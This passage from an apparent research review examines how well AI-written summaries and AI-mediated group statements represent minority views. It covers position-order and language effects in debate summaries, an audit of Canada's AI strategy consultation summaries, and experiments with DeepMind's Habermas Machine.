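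For each speaker, another model then read only the summary and wrote down what the summary attributed to that person. Software compared this text with the original speech. *Recall* measures how much of the speech appears in the summary, so omissions lower it. *Precision* measures how much of what the summary attributes to the speaker is supported by the speech, so misattribution lowers it. Suppose a member asks for more money for schools and opposes AI tutors. A summary that mentions only the money has high precision and low recall. A summary that describes her as supporting AI tutors has lower precision.

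The method depends on the model that reads the summaries, so the researchers tested four models in that role on a sample. The correlation between any two models' scores was at least 0.74. Three human experts also checked what the chosen model had extracted for 30 speakers and judged it accurate 96% of the time.

The table shows the average scores that Cunningham and colleagues' regression predicts for the first speaker, one in the middle, and the last. The differences between them show the size of the order effect. Each score combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. "In steps" means that the model summarized each speech separately before merging the results.

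| Model and method | First speaker | Middle | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, all at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in steps | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, all at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in steps | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, all at once | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, in steps | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Summarizing the debate in steps better represented people who spoke in the middle, but partly by representing those who spoke first less well. The choice of model mattered even more. GPT-5 represented a middle speaker better when it summarized the whole debate at once than Claude Sonnet 4 did when it summarized in steps.

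The order of comments had a larger effect than their language, but the order effect is easier to prevent because an organizer can shuffle the comments so that no group is always in the middle. Shuffling doesn't help people who are penalized for the language they write in, and that penalty affects the same people in every consultation. In the Claude models, speakers of languages other than English fared clearly worse, and working in steps mostly failed to help them. The two smallest models showed no measurable language gap for speakers in the middle of a debate, but only because they represented all of those speakers badly.

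Phi-4 at first left out so many speakers from every party that the left-of-centre parties' advantage in recall was hidden. Having the model work in steps reduced these omissions and made the advantage visible.

The evidence that summaries leave out some parties more than others is stronger than the evidence that misattribution does not differ by party. When a summary ignored a speaker completely, the researchers gave it the maximum precision score because it had attributed nothing false to that person. This is reasonable, but it means that a party whose speakers are often left out can appear to suffer less misattribution. It is also unclear whether the models responded to the party or to what its members talked about. Swapping the party labels on otherwise identical speeches would help answer that.

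### Counting positions before writing

If models lose minority views while reconciling conflicting comments, one remedy is to reconcile the comments before a model writes the summary. Aghaebe and colleagues call their version belief-level aggregation. A model first reads each text separately and records its author's position on a fixed list of topics. For a comment about schools, the record might be "AI in class: against; teacher training: in favour". An ordinary program then searches for the combined set of positions that differs least from the individual records. Finally, a language model turns each combined position into a sentence and joins the sentences into a paragraph. This last model never receives the original comments, so it cannot select among them.

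The test used film reviews and covered seven topics, such as plot, script and pacing. Critics openly disagreed on at least one topic for about 40% of the films. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on several criteria, including whether they covered the important opinions and whether they made disagreements explicit. The comparison below is with Fusion-of-N, a method in which the model combines all the reviews as it writes.

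| Model | Coverage, combined while writing | Coverage, combined beforehand | Disagreement, combined while writing | Disagreement, combined beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The Llama models improved greatly, partly because they avoided broken output. When the researchers inspected results for 50 films, they found many of the Llama summaries incomplete or unusable. Qwen3 14B hardly changed, and GPT-5 became worse at showing disagreement. Based on these results, an organizer with access to a leading model has little reason to expect better summaries from the method. It may still be worth using because it leaves a record of positions that people can check before they read any prose.

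Combining the positions can also erase a minority. Suppose 60 people favour AI in class and 40 oppose it. If the program picks the position with the fewest total disagreements, it will choose "in favour", which conflicts with 40 people rather than 60, and leave out the objectors' view. Aghaebe and colleagues averaged the results when several combinations did equally well, which can preserve an even split but not necessarily a lopsided one. An organizer could avoid the problem by giving the writing model the full counts.

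A fixed list of topics can also leave out part of a comment. If "writing skills" is not on the list, the comment from the mother in Porto might be reduced to "AI in class: against", without her condition that her daughter should learn to write first. Aghaebe and colleagues took their topics from the reviews themselves, and a consultation could take its topics from the comments, but a search for common topics will tend to miss rare ones.

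Other methods select comments before the model summarizes them. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) classifies opinions by features such as topic and sentiment, then picks a balanced sample for the model to summarize. On product reviews, hotel reviews and political posts, its summaries covered more topics than summaries of random samples. But balancing changes the proportions of opinions, so the summary can't show how common each one was.

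*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of selecting participants' own comments instead of writing a summary. It argues that each selected comment should represent about the same number of people. Otherwise, if seven comments are selected, two very popular ones could satisfy a basic rule of proportional representation, and the other five could be anything. Selecting comments keeps people's words intact, but if each of the seven represents about a seventh of participants, a group of 4% can still go unrepresented.

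Asking a model to be fair has had small effects. When Zhang and colleagues added a definition of fairness to the prompt, the share of GPT-3.5's summaries that under-represented at least one group fell from 51% to 47% for the Claritin tweets and from 73% to 67% for tweets about the 2016 American election. For restaurant reviews, the share stayed at about 22%.

### What people would do with the same comments

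Whether these faults are a reason to avoid AI depends on how well people would do instead. Nobody seems to have measured how many minority opinions human analysts preserve when they summarize a large public consultation. In DeliberationBank, people wrote the opinions and judged the summaries, but models wrote every summary. Aghaebe and colleagues used a human-written summary of each film's reviews as a reference, but did not report how well it covered dissenting critics.

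The nearest comparison is a 2023 study in which Zhang and colleagues examined 100 human-written summaries of Amazon and Yelp reviews. They called a summary unfair if any group of reviewers, such as those who gave low ratings, received less than 80% of its proportional share. They estimated these shares in three ways.

| How the researchers matched summary to reviews | Amazon, human | Amazon, GPT-3.5 | Yelp, human | Yelp, GPT-3.5 |
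|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 95% unfair | 68% unfair | 68% unfair | 21% unfair |
| Similar meaning (BERTScore) | 95% | 77% | 53% | 36% |
| Likelihood under a language model (BARTScore) | 92% | 93% | 56% | 64% |

People did worse than GPT-3.5 on two of the measures and slightly better on BARTScore. The BARTScore result matters because the researchers had tuned that measure to match human judgments of how much space each group received. The table therefore shows no clear winner, but it shows that human summaries can be very unbalanced, even when each covers only eight short reviews. Summarizing 10,000 political comments would be much harder, and the summarizer might also have stronger opinions about politics than about a chair or a restaurant.

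*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) provides indirect evidence by comparing AI-written statements with Swiss parties' press releases on 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The AI statements generally covered more of the viewpoints within each party, despite a limit of about 150 words that the press releases didn't have. But those viewpoints came from AI simulations of lawmakers. Press releases also have a different purpose from summaries, since parties usually want to appear united.

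Some evidence suggests that human readers also miss possible interpretations. Najera and colleagues had one person label 40 of the comments about food shops. After seeing the models' labels, the person changed 21 of their own. Twelve of the new labels matched interpretations that a model had already offered, and neither the person nor the models had offered the other nine before. A single analyst may therefore be a weak standard for judging a model, and it may be most useful to have people and several models read the same comments independently.

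In a fairly simple direct test, analysts could summarize the same 300 opinions that the models received, with a time limit like that of a real consultation. The people who wrote the opinions could then rate the human and AI summaries without knowing which was which. If minority participants gave both low ratings, the cause would more likely be the difficulty of fitting 300 opinions onto one page than anything particular to AI.

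## Canada's AI strategy consultation and the audit of its summaries

The tests above show what models tend to leave out of summaries. In a real consultation, officials also choose the questions, check the software's work and edit the report. The best-documented case is Canada's consultation on its AI strategy. The industry ministry, ISED, published both the responses and its summaries, so Mahajan could compare them.

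### From 64,600 responses to short summaries

The consultation ran from October 1 to 31, 2025. 11,383 people gave more than 64,600 responses to 26 questions, so the average participant answered fewer than six. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), 83% took part as individuals and the rest mostly on behalf of organizations. The questions covered eight topics, from research to security, and many presupposed that AI use would grow. They covered how to build public trust in AI and where adoption had the greatest potential, but not whether Canada should adopt more AI.

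ISED used a survey analysis tool and four language models (Cohere Command A, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash) to clean the responses and sort them by theme and sentiment. Human reviewers checked the results at several stages. Outside experts suggested using reports from the government's AI task force to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions", so the ministry knew it might miss some. But the task force's 28 members were largely executives and academics, so a search guided by their reports may miss people who reject AI outright.

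The published report has a short summary for each topic. The summaries on education and public trust are six sentences each. The education summary lists calls for AI literacy for everyone, advanced training for specialists and AI education in schools. Objections appear only in its last sentence, which mentions job losses, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency". The public trust summary is more critical. According to its last sentence, many participants "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI" and demanded strict regulation. Neither summary includes how many people held any view.

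### How the audit measures coverage

To audit these two summaries, Mahajan combined each person's answers to the three questions on a topic into one text. Removing very short, French, duplicate and off-topic texts left 2,496 on education and 2,757 on trust. An OpenAI embedding model then turned each text, and each sentence of the official summaries, into a list of 3,072 numbers.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A participant's coverage score is the highest similarity between that person's text and any of the six summary sentences:

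*c*(*i*) = max over *j* of cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the embedding of participant *i*'s text and *s*ⱼ is the embedding of sentence *j*. Suppose the mother in Porto had taken part, and her text had similarities of 0.31, 0.36, 0.28, 0.47, 0.33 and 0.42 with the six sentences. Her coverage score would be 0.47, and the other five sentences would not affect it.

A score of 0.47 means little without a comparison, so Mahajan created a random baseline. A program picked six participants' texts at random, treated them as the summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage. It repeated this 2,000 times.

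The audit also used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one collection of points, here embeddings, would have to move to match another. Each summary sentence has to be matched with a sixth of the participants. Suppose a smaller summary has only two sentences, and that 60 people want AI training and 40 oppose AI, with the two opinions 10 units apart. If both sentences are about training, all 40 opponents have to move 10 units. If each opinion gets one sentence, each sentence is matched with 50 people, so only ten have to move. Coverage is then perfect because everyone's opinion has a matching sentence, but the Wasserstein distance is still above zero because a 60–40 split has become 50–50.

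| | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage, official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage, six random texts | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Difference in coverage | −9.1% | −8.0% |
| Wasserstein distance, official summary | 0.706 | 0.684 |
| Wasserstein distance, six random texts | 0.671 | 0.665 |
| Wasserstein distance, texts chosen to minimize it | 0.594 | 0.580 |

Higher coverage and lower distance are better. Both official summaries did worse than the average random draw on both measures. On coverage, the gap was about 2.1 standard deviations of the random draws. If the draws followed a bell curve, about one in 55 would do at least as badly as the official summary. Mahajan reports a probability below one in 1,000, which would require the draws to be distributed quite differently. The Wasserstein distance results are weaker. By the same calculation, about 6% of random draws on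 education and 21% on trust would be at least as far from the participants as the official summary was.

### Is the random baseline fair?

Six randomly chosen texts have an advantage over the official summaries that is unrelated to fairness, because participants all wrote as members of the public answering the same questions, while the summaries are in official prose. Embeddings mainly capture meaning, but they also reflect style and vocabulary. "I don't trust these companies with my kids' data" may therefore be closer to another parent's complaint about something else than to "Concerns include bias, privacy breaches, job displacement", even though the official sentence mentions privacy.

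Length may help the random texts too. Each one can answer three questions, so six of them may raise many more points than six sentences.

Mahajan was aware of the problem of style, and the audit's methods include rewriting the official summary in a different style and measuring it again. The main results do not include the outcome, so readers cannot tell how much of the 8% or 9% gap comes from missing opinions and how much from official language. A better baseline would be several other six-sentence summaries of the same responses in the same official style. If most of them had higher coverage than the published one, style could not explain the difference.

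Mahajan describes the random baseline as a minimum that a coherent summary should exceed, and acknowledges that six random comments would not make a usable policy document. But a summary can represent opinions well and still fall below this minimum because of how it is written. The comparison is a reason to examine the summaries more closely, but it does not prove that they are unfair.

### Who counted as excluded

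The audit counted participants as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average. This applied to 421 people on education (16.9%) and 422 on trust (15.3%).

These totals show very little, because about 16% of values in any bell-shaped distribution are more than one standard deviation below the average. If a better summary raised everyone's coverage by 0.2, the average would also rise by 0.2 and the audit would still count the same 421 people as excluded. Mahajan also tried other cutoffs. At half a standard deviation below the average, the audit counted 31.8% as excluded on education and 26.4% on trust, compared with 31% in a bell curve. At two standard deviations, it counted 1.6% and 4.6%, compared with 2.3%.

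The differences between groups are more informative. Software sorted the texts into nine clusters on education and seven on trust, and GPT-4o-mini named each cluster based on its ten most typical texts. The table shows the clusters for which the article gives exclusion rates.

| Topic and cluster | People | Excluded | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education: critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% | 0.325 |
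| Education: opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% | 0.401 |
| Education: holistic education and community | 304 | 34.5% | 0.422 |
| Education: scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% | 0.576 |
| Education: AI integration in education systems | 357 | 0.3% | 0.573 |
| Education: workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% | 0.705 |
| Trust: distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% | 0.309 |
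| Trust: trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% | 0.414 |
| Trust: rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% | 0.447 |
| Trust: building trust through education and regulation | 584 | 1.7% | 0.556 |
| Trust: building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% | 0.648 |

The table shows a less consistent pattern than the one Mahajan calls unambiguous, in which critics of AI were excluded and supporters included. Only 0.7% of the people sceptical about AI in education were excluded. The table omits another cluster of 415 people, labelled "scepticism towards AI trustworthiness", but the published totals imply that at most about ten of them were excluded. Half of the people in the cluster about transparency and regulation were excluded, although the official summary opens with the statement that trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance.

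The overall pattern holds when all the sceptical and opposed clusters are combined, including those with good coverage. The published figures then imply that the audit excluded 34% of critics on education and about 30% on trust, compared with about 8% of everyone else on each topic. This difference is large, but much smaller than the one between 88% and zero. It also depends on the cluster names, each of which a model chose from ten texts, even though clusters contained up to 584.

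The coverage score is an imperfect measure of whom a summary leaves out or misrepresents. Embeddings often place "AI belongs in every classroom" close to "AI belongs in no classroom", because the subject and most of the words are the same. A sceptic can therefore get a high score from a sentence that supports the opposite position, which may be one reason the scepticism cluster scored so well. The score can also flag people as excluded when the summary has reasonably generalized their specific complaint.

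Reading the summaries helps to check the figures. People in the cluster criticizing educational technology raised concerns about data exploitation and corporate influence over schools, but neither concern appears in the official summary's sentences on education. On trust, people in the most excluded cluster doubted that anyone could hold technology companies accountable. The official summary presents this scepticism as a demand for strict regulation, although people who think regulation will fail are not asking for it.

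Whether the summaries should have included these points depends on how much space each group deserved. The education critics made up 7% of participants, so in proportion to their numbers they would get less than half a sentence out of six. A random draw of six participants would leave them all out about 65% of the time. But the three sceptical and opposed clusters together made up about 35% of participants on education and 34% on trust, which would give them about two sentences out of six. The trust summary roughly meets that standard, with one sentence on concerns and another on scepticism. The education summary has only one sentence on concerns, which ends by saying that they reinforce the need for "human-centred education". This simple count supports the charge of under-representation more strongly for education than for trust.

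### What predicted a low score

Mahajan also looked for features of writing that predicted low coverage. After statistical adjustment, responses in the shortest fifth scored 0.039 lower on education and 0.037 lower on trust, about a third of a standard deviation. Responses that were unusual for their cluster scored 0.010 lower on education and 0.006 lower on trust. Responses with assertive words such as "must" and "essential" scored 0.023 and 0.025 higher.

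The adjustment is questionable as a way to estimate the effect of brevity. It is meant to compare short and long responses that are otherwise alike, but it also holds word count constant, which is impossible when comparing short responses with long ones. Longer responses also scored higher in a simpler regression, so the direction of the effect is probably right even if its exact size is not. Mahajan acknowledges that education, expertise and language could affect both how people write and how well the summary covers their responses, and so avoids interpreting the results as strictly causal.

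Even if brevity lowers the score, the summary may not be at fault, because a five-word answer gives the embedding model little to match with any sentence, however fair the summary is. The effect of brevity is also far too small to explain the differences between clusters. The gap in average coverage between the workforce cluster and the critics of educational technology was 0.38, about ten times the brevity effect.

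The article is inconsistent about assertive language. According to its discussion section, people who write directly rather than cautiously receive lower coverage, but in its results, assertive writing raised scores more than cautious writing did.

The same people also tended to be excluded on both topics. Of the 2,392 participants who answered on both, the audit counted 154 as excluded each time, when only about 54 would be expected if the two exclusions were unrelated. Mahajan concludes that some citizens may be invisible to AI summaries because of how they write. But someone who rejects AI in schools will probably also reject it when asked about public trust, so the overlap could come from people's opinions as much as their writing style.

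Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding models and found the same clusters at a disadvantage. The models' labels for whether a given person was excluded matched in 86% to 91% of cases, but two unrelated labels that each excluded 16% of people would match 73% of the time. The method is therefore more reliable for finding neglected groups than for determining whether a summary included a particular person.

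### A test that most short summaries would fail

The audit also compared key phrases in the summary with those in participants' responses. On education, 76.7% of the summary's phrases appeared in the responses, but only 13.2% of participants' phrases appeared in the summary. On trust, the figures were 83.3% and 18.2%. Mahajan considers this imbalance "inconsistent with good-faith compression" and argues that a fair summary would have similar figures in both directions.

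The imbalance comes from shortening thousands of texts to six sentences. The software extracted 2,272 different phrases from the education responses and 30 from the summary. Even an unbiased summary of that length would leave out most of the participants' phrases, though almost all the phrases it used would be theirs. The imbalance would be evidence of bias only if the summary kept supporters' phrases more often than critics', and these totals don't separate the two.

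In the audit's analysis of tone, GPT-4o-mini compared each of the six education sentences with the ten most similar texts from participants. It classified four sentences as softening what people had said and one as reversing their position. The last classification looks like a mistake. According to the official sentence, participants emphasized critical thinking over narrow technical training. They wanted critical thinking to replace AI training, so the summary weakens their position but doesn't reverse it. The model's answers on education were fairly consistent over five runs, but that doesn't show they were right. Its answers on trust were too inconsistent for Mahajan to use.

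### Software or officials?

Mahajan attributes the omissions to a structural property of AI summarization, but the audit compares only the original responses with the published text. Its coverage scores would be the same whether a model put objections in a vague category, a model left them out of a draft, or an official removed them during editing.

The information that could separate these causes is not public. In an opinion article for BetaKit, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost points out that ISED has not disclosed its prompts, classification criteria or human review procedures. It also has not identified which passages of the report came from a model. If ISED published the intermediate outputs, an auditor could find the stage where an objection disappeared.

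Some of ISED's own texts soften the scepticism that participants expressed. The full report mentions strong scepticism in its section on trust, and says elsewhere that participants were "divided between optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks". Its conclusion describes a "general consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance. The shortest version, the web page *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, doesn't mention scepticism under trust. It lists risks to address and recommends enforcing compliance and expanding AI literacy. The scepticism was still present after the responses were sorted, so whoever or whatever wrote the shorter versions left it out.

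The law professor Teresa Scassa thinks the consensus suited the government. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, she finds repeated calls for meaningful regulation in the body of the report, but mainly softer measures such as audits and certification in its conclusion. She slightly overstates the contrast, because the conclusion also mentions strict liability laws. She adds that people spin results without AI too, but that describing a technical process can make the results look more objective than they are.

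The law professor Michael Geist found similar softening in ISED's summary of the 32 task force reports, which went through the same process. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), he used ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarize the reports and compared the results with ISED's version. Some experts wanted regulation quickly and others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and hurt Canadian companies, but ISED's summary presented trust as a goal everyone agreed on. However, Geist had asked the models for areas of disagreement, so they were more likely to report some. The comparison shows that a model can find these disputes when asked, which suggests that instructions or editing may matter as much as the technology.

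Some opposition was missing from the responses before any software processed them. More than 150 individuals and organizations signed an open letter criticizing the short deadline and the survey questions, and Scassa reports that the civil society groups behind the letter said they would boycott the consultation. They later organized their own.

### The reanalysis and the government's reply

Journalists also tried to supply the numbers missing from the official report. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. Environmental harms appeared in 27% and productivity in 21%. BetaKit concluded that the public was divided and that productivity might matter less to participants than the official report implied.

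Keywords are a rough guide to opinion. The analysis counted words such as "ethical" and "privacy" as signs of concern about harm, but the government asked in one question how to keep research "ethically grounded", so some participants may have repeated that wording. One entry can also mention both benefits and harms. The percentages show that harms were a major subject, but not how many people opposed AI.

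BetaKit asked the AI minister's office how the government had weighted the responses. A spokesperson pointed to the published summary and data, and said the government was working to reach underrepresented groups, but did not answer the question about weighting. The government does not seem to have replied publicly to Mahajan's audit.

Opposition politicians and independent experts called the 50-page strategy, released in 2026, "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026). That makes it hard to judge whether the objections missing from the summaries would have changed anything. From July to September, the ministry ran another consultation on AI transparency, announced in ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026).

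### The missing French responses

Canada has two official languages, but the audit examined only responses in English. Mahajan removed 71 French responses on education and 83 on trust, using a filter that looked for common French words. The audit therefore can't show whether the summaries represented French speakers better or worse than English speakers.

ISED gives no breakdown by language, but few French speakers appear to have taken part. The removed responses were only about 3% of the total on each topic, while roughly one in five Canadians speaks French as a first language. Quebec, where most French speakers live, has more than a fifth of Canada's population but accounted for 7.6% of the 3,132 participants who gave a location. ISED's description of its method does not mention whether the software translated French responses or sorted them in the original.

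Adding the French responses to the same analysis would not be enough, because a French text may score lower against an English sentence even if the two mean the same thing. A fairer test would compare French responses with the official French summary, and English translations of those responses with the English summary. If French speakers scored lower both ways, translation of the summary would be an unlikely explanation. With 71 and 83 responses, though, the test could detect only large differences.

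The official French text also differs from the English on public trust. The English conclusion reports a "general consensus among participants", while ISED's French edition reads *Il a également été convenu que* ("It was also agreed that"). The French omits "general", so a reader in Quebec may think that participants had reached an actual agreement.

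## Whether AI-written group statements represent the people who disagree

The people who answered Canada's consultation could not approve or reject the summaries of their responses. A group statement needs participants' approval, which gives dissenters some leverage but also creates an incentive to state their objections vaguely. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough test so far, a set of experiments on Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the UK.

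### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

If the mother in Porto joined four parents who want AI in class, each of the five would privately spend five minutes writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A language model would then read all five opinions and draft 16 candidate statements. The researchers made this model by further training Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, on statements that earlier groups had rated highly.

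A second, much smaller model predicts how each of the five would rank the 16 candidates. Based on what a person wrote, it gives every candidate a score *r* for that person. The difference between two scores determines how likely the person is to prefer one candidate to another:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Suppose "Keep AI out of class until pupils can write on their own" scores 2.5 for the mother and "Introduce AI gradually, with trained teachers" scores 0.5. The formula then gives an 88% chance that she prefers the first.

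The machine uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election among the candidate statements. Its voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements two at a time, and one that beats all the others wins. Near-identical statements don't split the vote, which is useful because a model may draft the same statement several times in slightly different words.

The machine repeats this to produce several winners, which the participants rate and rank themselves. The same voting rule picks one, and everyone writes a private critique of it. The machine then drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account, and the participants rank those too. Finally, each person chooses between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

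The election gives the mother little influence. If the other four all prefer a statement supporting gradual introduction, it beats hers four to one however strongly she objects, and her ranking matters only where the others disagree. She has more influence over the drafting, because the model reads her opinion, and over the revision, because it reads her critique.

### The comparison with human mediators

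To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and agreed with its statements more strongly. The machine's statements were longer, with an average of 126 words compared with 105, but their advantage in agreement remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

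The 56% figure doesn't show what dissenters thought. In a group split four to one, the four might prefer the machine's statement 65% of the time and the dissenter only 20%, and the average would still be 56%. The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements, and they found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view or summarized the opinions fairly. The article's one-page overview nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages with outside judges. This may refer to the raters' separate judgment that the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

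The mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment provides little evidence about professional facilitators. It also left out the critique round, when the machine may help dissenters most.

Readers may have preferred the AI's statements because they were more fluent. Adjusting for length doesn't rule this out, because a text can be polished without being long. Researchers could easily test this by having a model polish the human mediators' statements without changing their content. If the AI's lead then disappeared, that would suggest it came from style. In Communications of the ACM, Sætra raises the related possibility that people might judge identical statements differently depending on whether they think a person or an AI wrote them. Hiding or swapping the names on the statements would test that just as easily.

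No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison. All the trials took place in one country and one language, so they can't show how the machine treats someone whose opinion reaches it in translation. Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. (Sharoff describes all 5,734 as a representative sample, but only one group of 200 was.)

### How much weight the dissenters received

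The main experiments involved 1,692 people and 1,047 rounds of deliberation, and 77% of the rounds began with a disagreement. To measure whose side a statement took, Tessler and colleagues wrote a sentence for each side of every question, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes" and its opposite. They computed embeddings of the two sentences and drew a line between them. Every opinion and every group statement then had a position on that line. The researchers calculated which mixture of the two camps' positions best reproduced the statement's:

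statement = *w* × minority position + (1 − *w*) × majority position

If 0 means "no" and 1 means "yes", and the average position is 0.8 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority, then raising the minority weight *w* from 0.29 to 0.36 moves the statement from 0.63 to 0.58.

In the experiments, minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and the initial statements gave them a proportional weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. A separate experiment with 245 people supports the idea that critiques matter. Everyone wrote a critique, but the machine used critiques for only some of the revised statements, and participants ranked the statements that used them higher.

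This is good evidence that the machine's statements don't just reflect the majority's view, but vague wording could produce the same numbers. "Decisions about AI in schools should put children's learning first" takes no side, so it would probably land near 0.5. In the example above, the formula would convert that to a minority weight of 0.5, although the sentence contains nothing the mother asked for. The measure doesn't distinguish between a statement that moves towards the minority by including its condition and one that does so by dropping the majority's demand. The line also records whether people are for or against something, but not why.

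The minorities in these experiments also mostly held fairly common opinions. Anyone outnumbered in a group of five counted as a minority, even if most of the country agreed with them. A view held by 4% of the public would appear in only about 18% of randomly formed groups of five. The result is therefore better evidence about ordinary disagreements than about the rare comments that summaries of large consultations tend to leave out.

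Participants moved towards the majority, even though the revised statements moved towards the minority. Depending on the experiment, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues checked whether this was because participants had read more statements on the majority's side, and found no clear relationship.

### Did people move towards one another or towards the text?

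Deliberation left groups somewhat less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the smaller camp's percentage share from the larger one's, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the larger side in one of every five groups. In one of the three main experiments, the share of groups in complete agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

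Another 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions, and their groups did not become less divided. Tessler and colleagues conclude that mediation reduced division and that seeing other opinions was not enough. But these participants also had no critique round, so the two conditions differed in more than the group statement. When a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, opinions converged similarly, which suggests the procedure may matter more than the AI.

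Critics might reply that people moved towards a persuasive text and not towards one another. The data can only partly test this. Participants who agreed more strongly with the final statement also moved more towards the initial opinions of the rest of their group, but the machine had built the statement from those opinions, so the two kinds of movement look alike. Giving some groups a deliberately slanted statement would separate them, because people who shifted in the direction of the slant would be following the text.

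The participants' own reports are hard to interpret too. In 60.3% of rounds they said their view had not changed, yet in 66.6% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. They must have given both answers in at least 26.9% of rounds. In those rounds, either the statement expressed their view better than what they had written in five minutes, or its wording was so smooth that they overlooked what it had changed.

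*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compares the influence of AI with that of conversation. Some participants reflected on a policy with an AI's guidance before a group discussion, and a control group did not. Before the discussion, opinions shifted by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale in the AI-guided group and 0.24 points in the control group. During the discussion, they shifted by 0.55 and 0.70 points, respectively. The AI therefore seems to have affected when opinions shifted more than how much they shifted overall. According to the paper, the early shift could reflect either careful thought or steering by the AI.

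### Vague wording and approval

A system that aims for approval will tend to produce vague statements. Konya and colleagues observed in their work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that diverse groups agree more easily on abstract statements than on concrete ones, and they call for automatic measures of concreteness to offset this. The tendency grows with the size of the group. If each person independently has a 10% chance of rejecting any specific proposal, a group of five will accept it unanimously 59% of the time, but a group of 50 only 0.5% of the time.

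Outside raters judged the machine's statements more informative than the human ones, which is evidence against serious vagueness in groups of five. Tessler and colleagues fear that statements for much larger groups could be bland. The ratings offer little evidence about that, because nobody has yet tested the machine on the hundreds or thousands of people its supporters have in mind.

Two newer studies show that agreement can be a poor sign of substance. In *Agora* (2026), people practised writing consensus policies with AI personas. Those who used the full tool wrote statements that scored higher on a composite measure of quality than the control group's, but the control group matched them on predicted support by revising repeatedly. The support figures are a model's predictions, and real voters might have been less supportive.

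*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) placed AI agents among human participants, but not as mediators. In some conditions the groups converged strongly, but on expressions that were more abstract and less informative. People usually resisted expressions they thought came from an AI, but they resisted less in these same conditions. Measuring only the level of agreement might not reveal that the expressions had become less informative.

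Some critics reject agreement as a goal altogether. DeepMind named the machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his theory of how rational people reach agreement through free discussion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that even Habermas did not want deliberation structured to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a group statement as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". Their experiments can't confirm that people did so, because the researchers measured endorsement by asking participants whether they personally agreed with the statement, not whether it was fair to everyone.

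The researchers published the participants' ratings, so others could use existing data to address part of the vagueness objection. New readers could list the policies that each winning statement rules out. If a statement about AI in schools is compatible with both a ban and compulsory use, its approval rating means little.

Designers can also treat a vague statement as a starting point for further discussion. *Beyond Moderation* describes an experiment in which an AI wrote consensus statements between rounds of an online discussion, participants voted on them, and the AI then proposed specific points for the next round. Participants preferred these discussions and found them more nuanced. The effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views, which is encouraging for dissenters, although people with extreme views aren't always in the minority.

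### When the prediction is wrong about someone

The simulated election depends on a model's predictions of what each person would like. The mother's objection is conditional, but a model might treat it as general nervousness about technology and predict that she would welcome "Introduce AI gradually". If every statement containing her condition then loses the election, she never gets to vote for one.

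The model learned from other people's rankings, so it may be least accurate for people unlike them, such as those over 65, who were under-represented in its training data. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) tested eight leading reward models, which score texts by how much people are expected to like them, and found that average scores differed significantly between groups in every model. The best-performing models tended to have smaller gaps. These were general models rather than predictors of one person's rankings, so the result doesn't show that the Habermas Machine has the same fault, but it is a reason to check.

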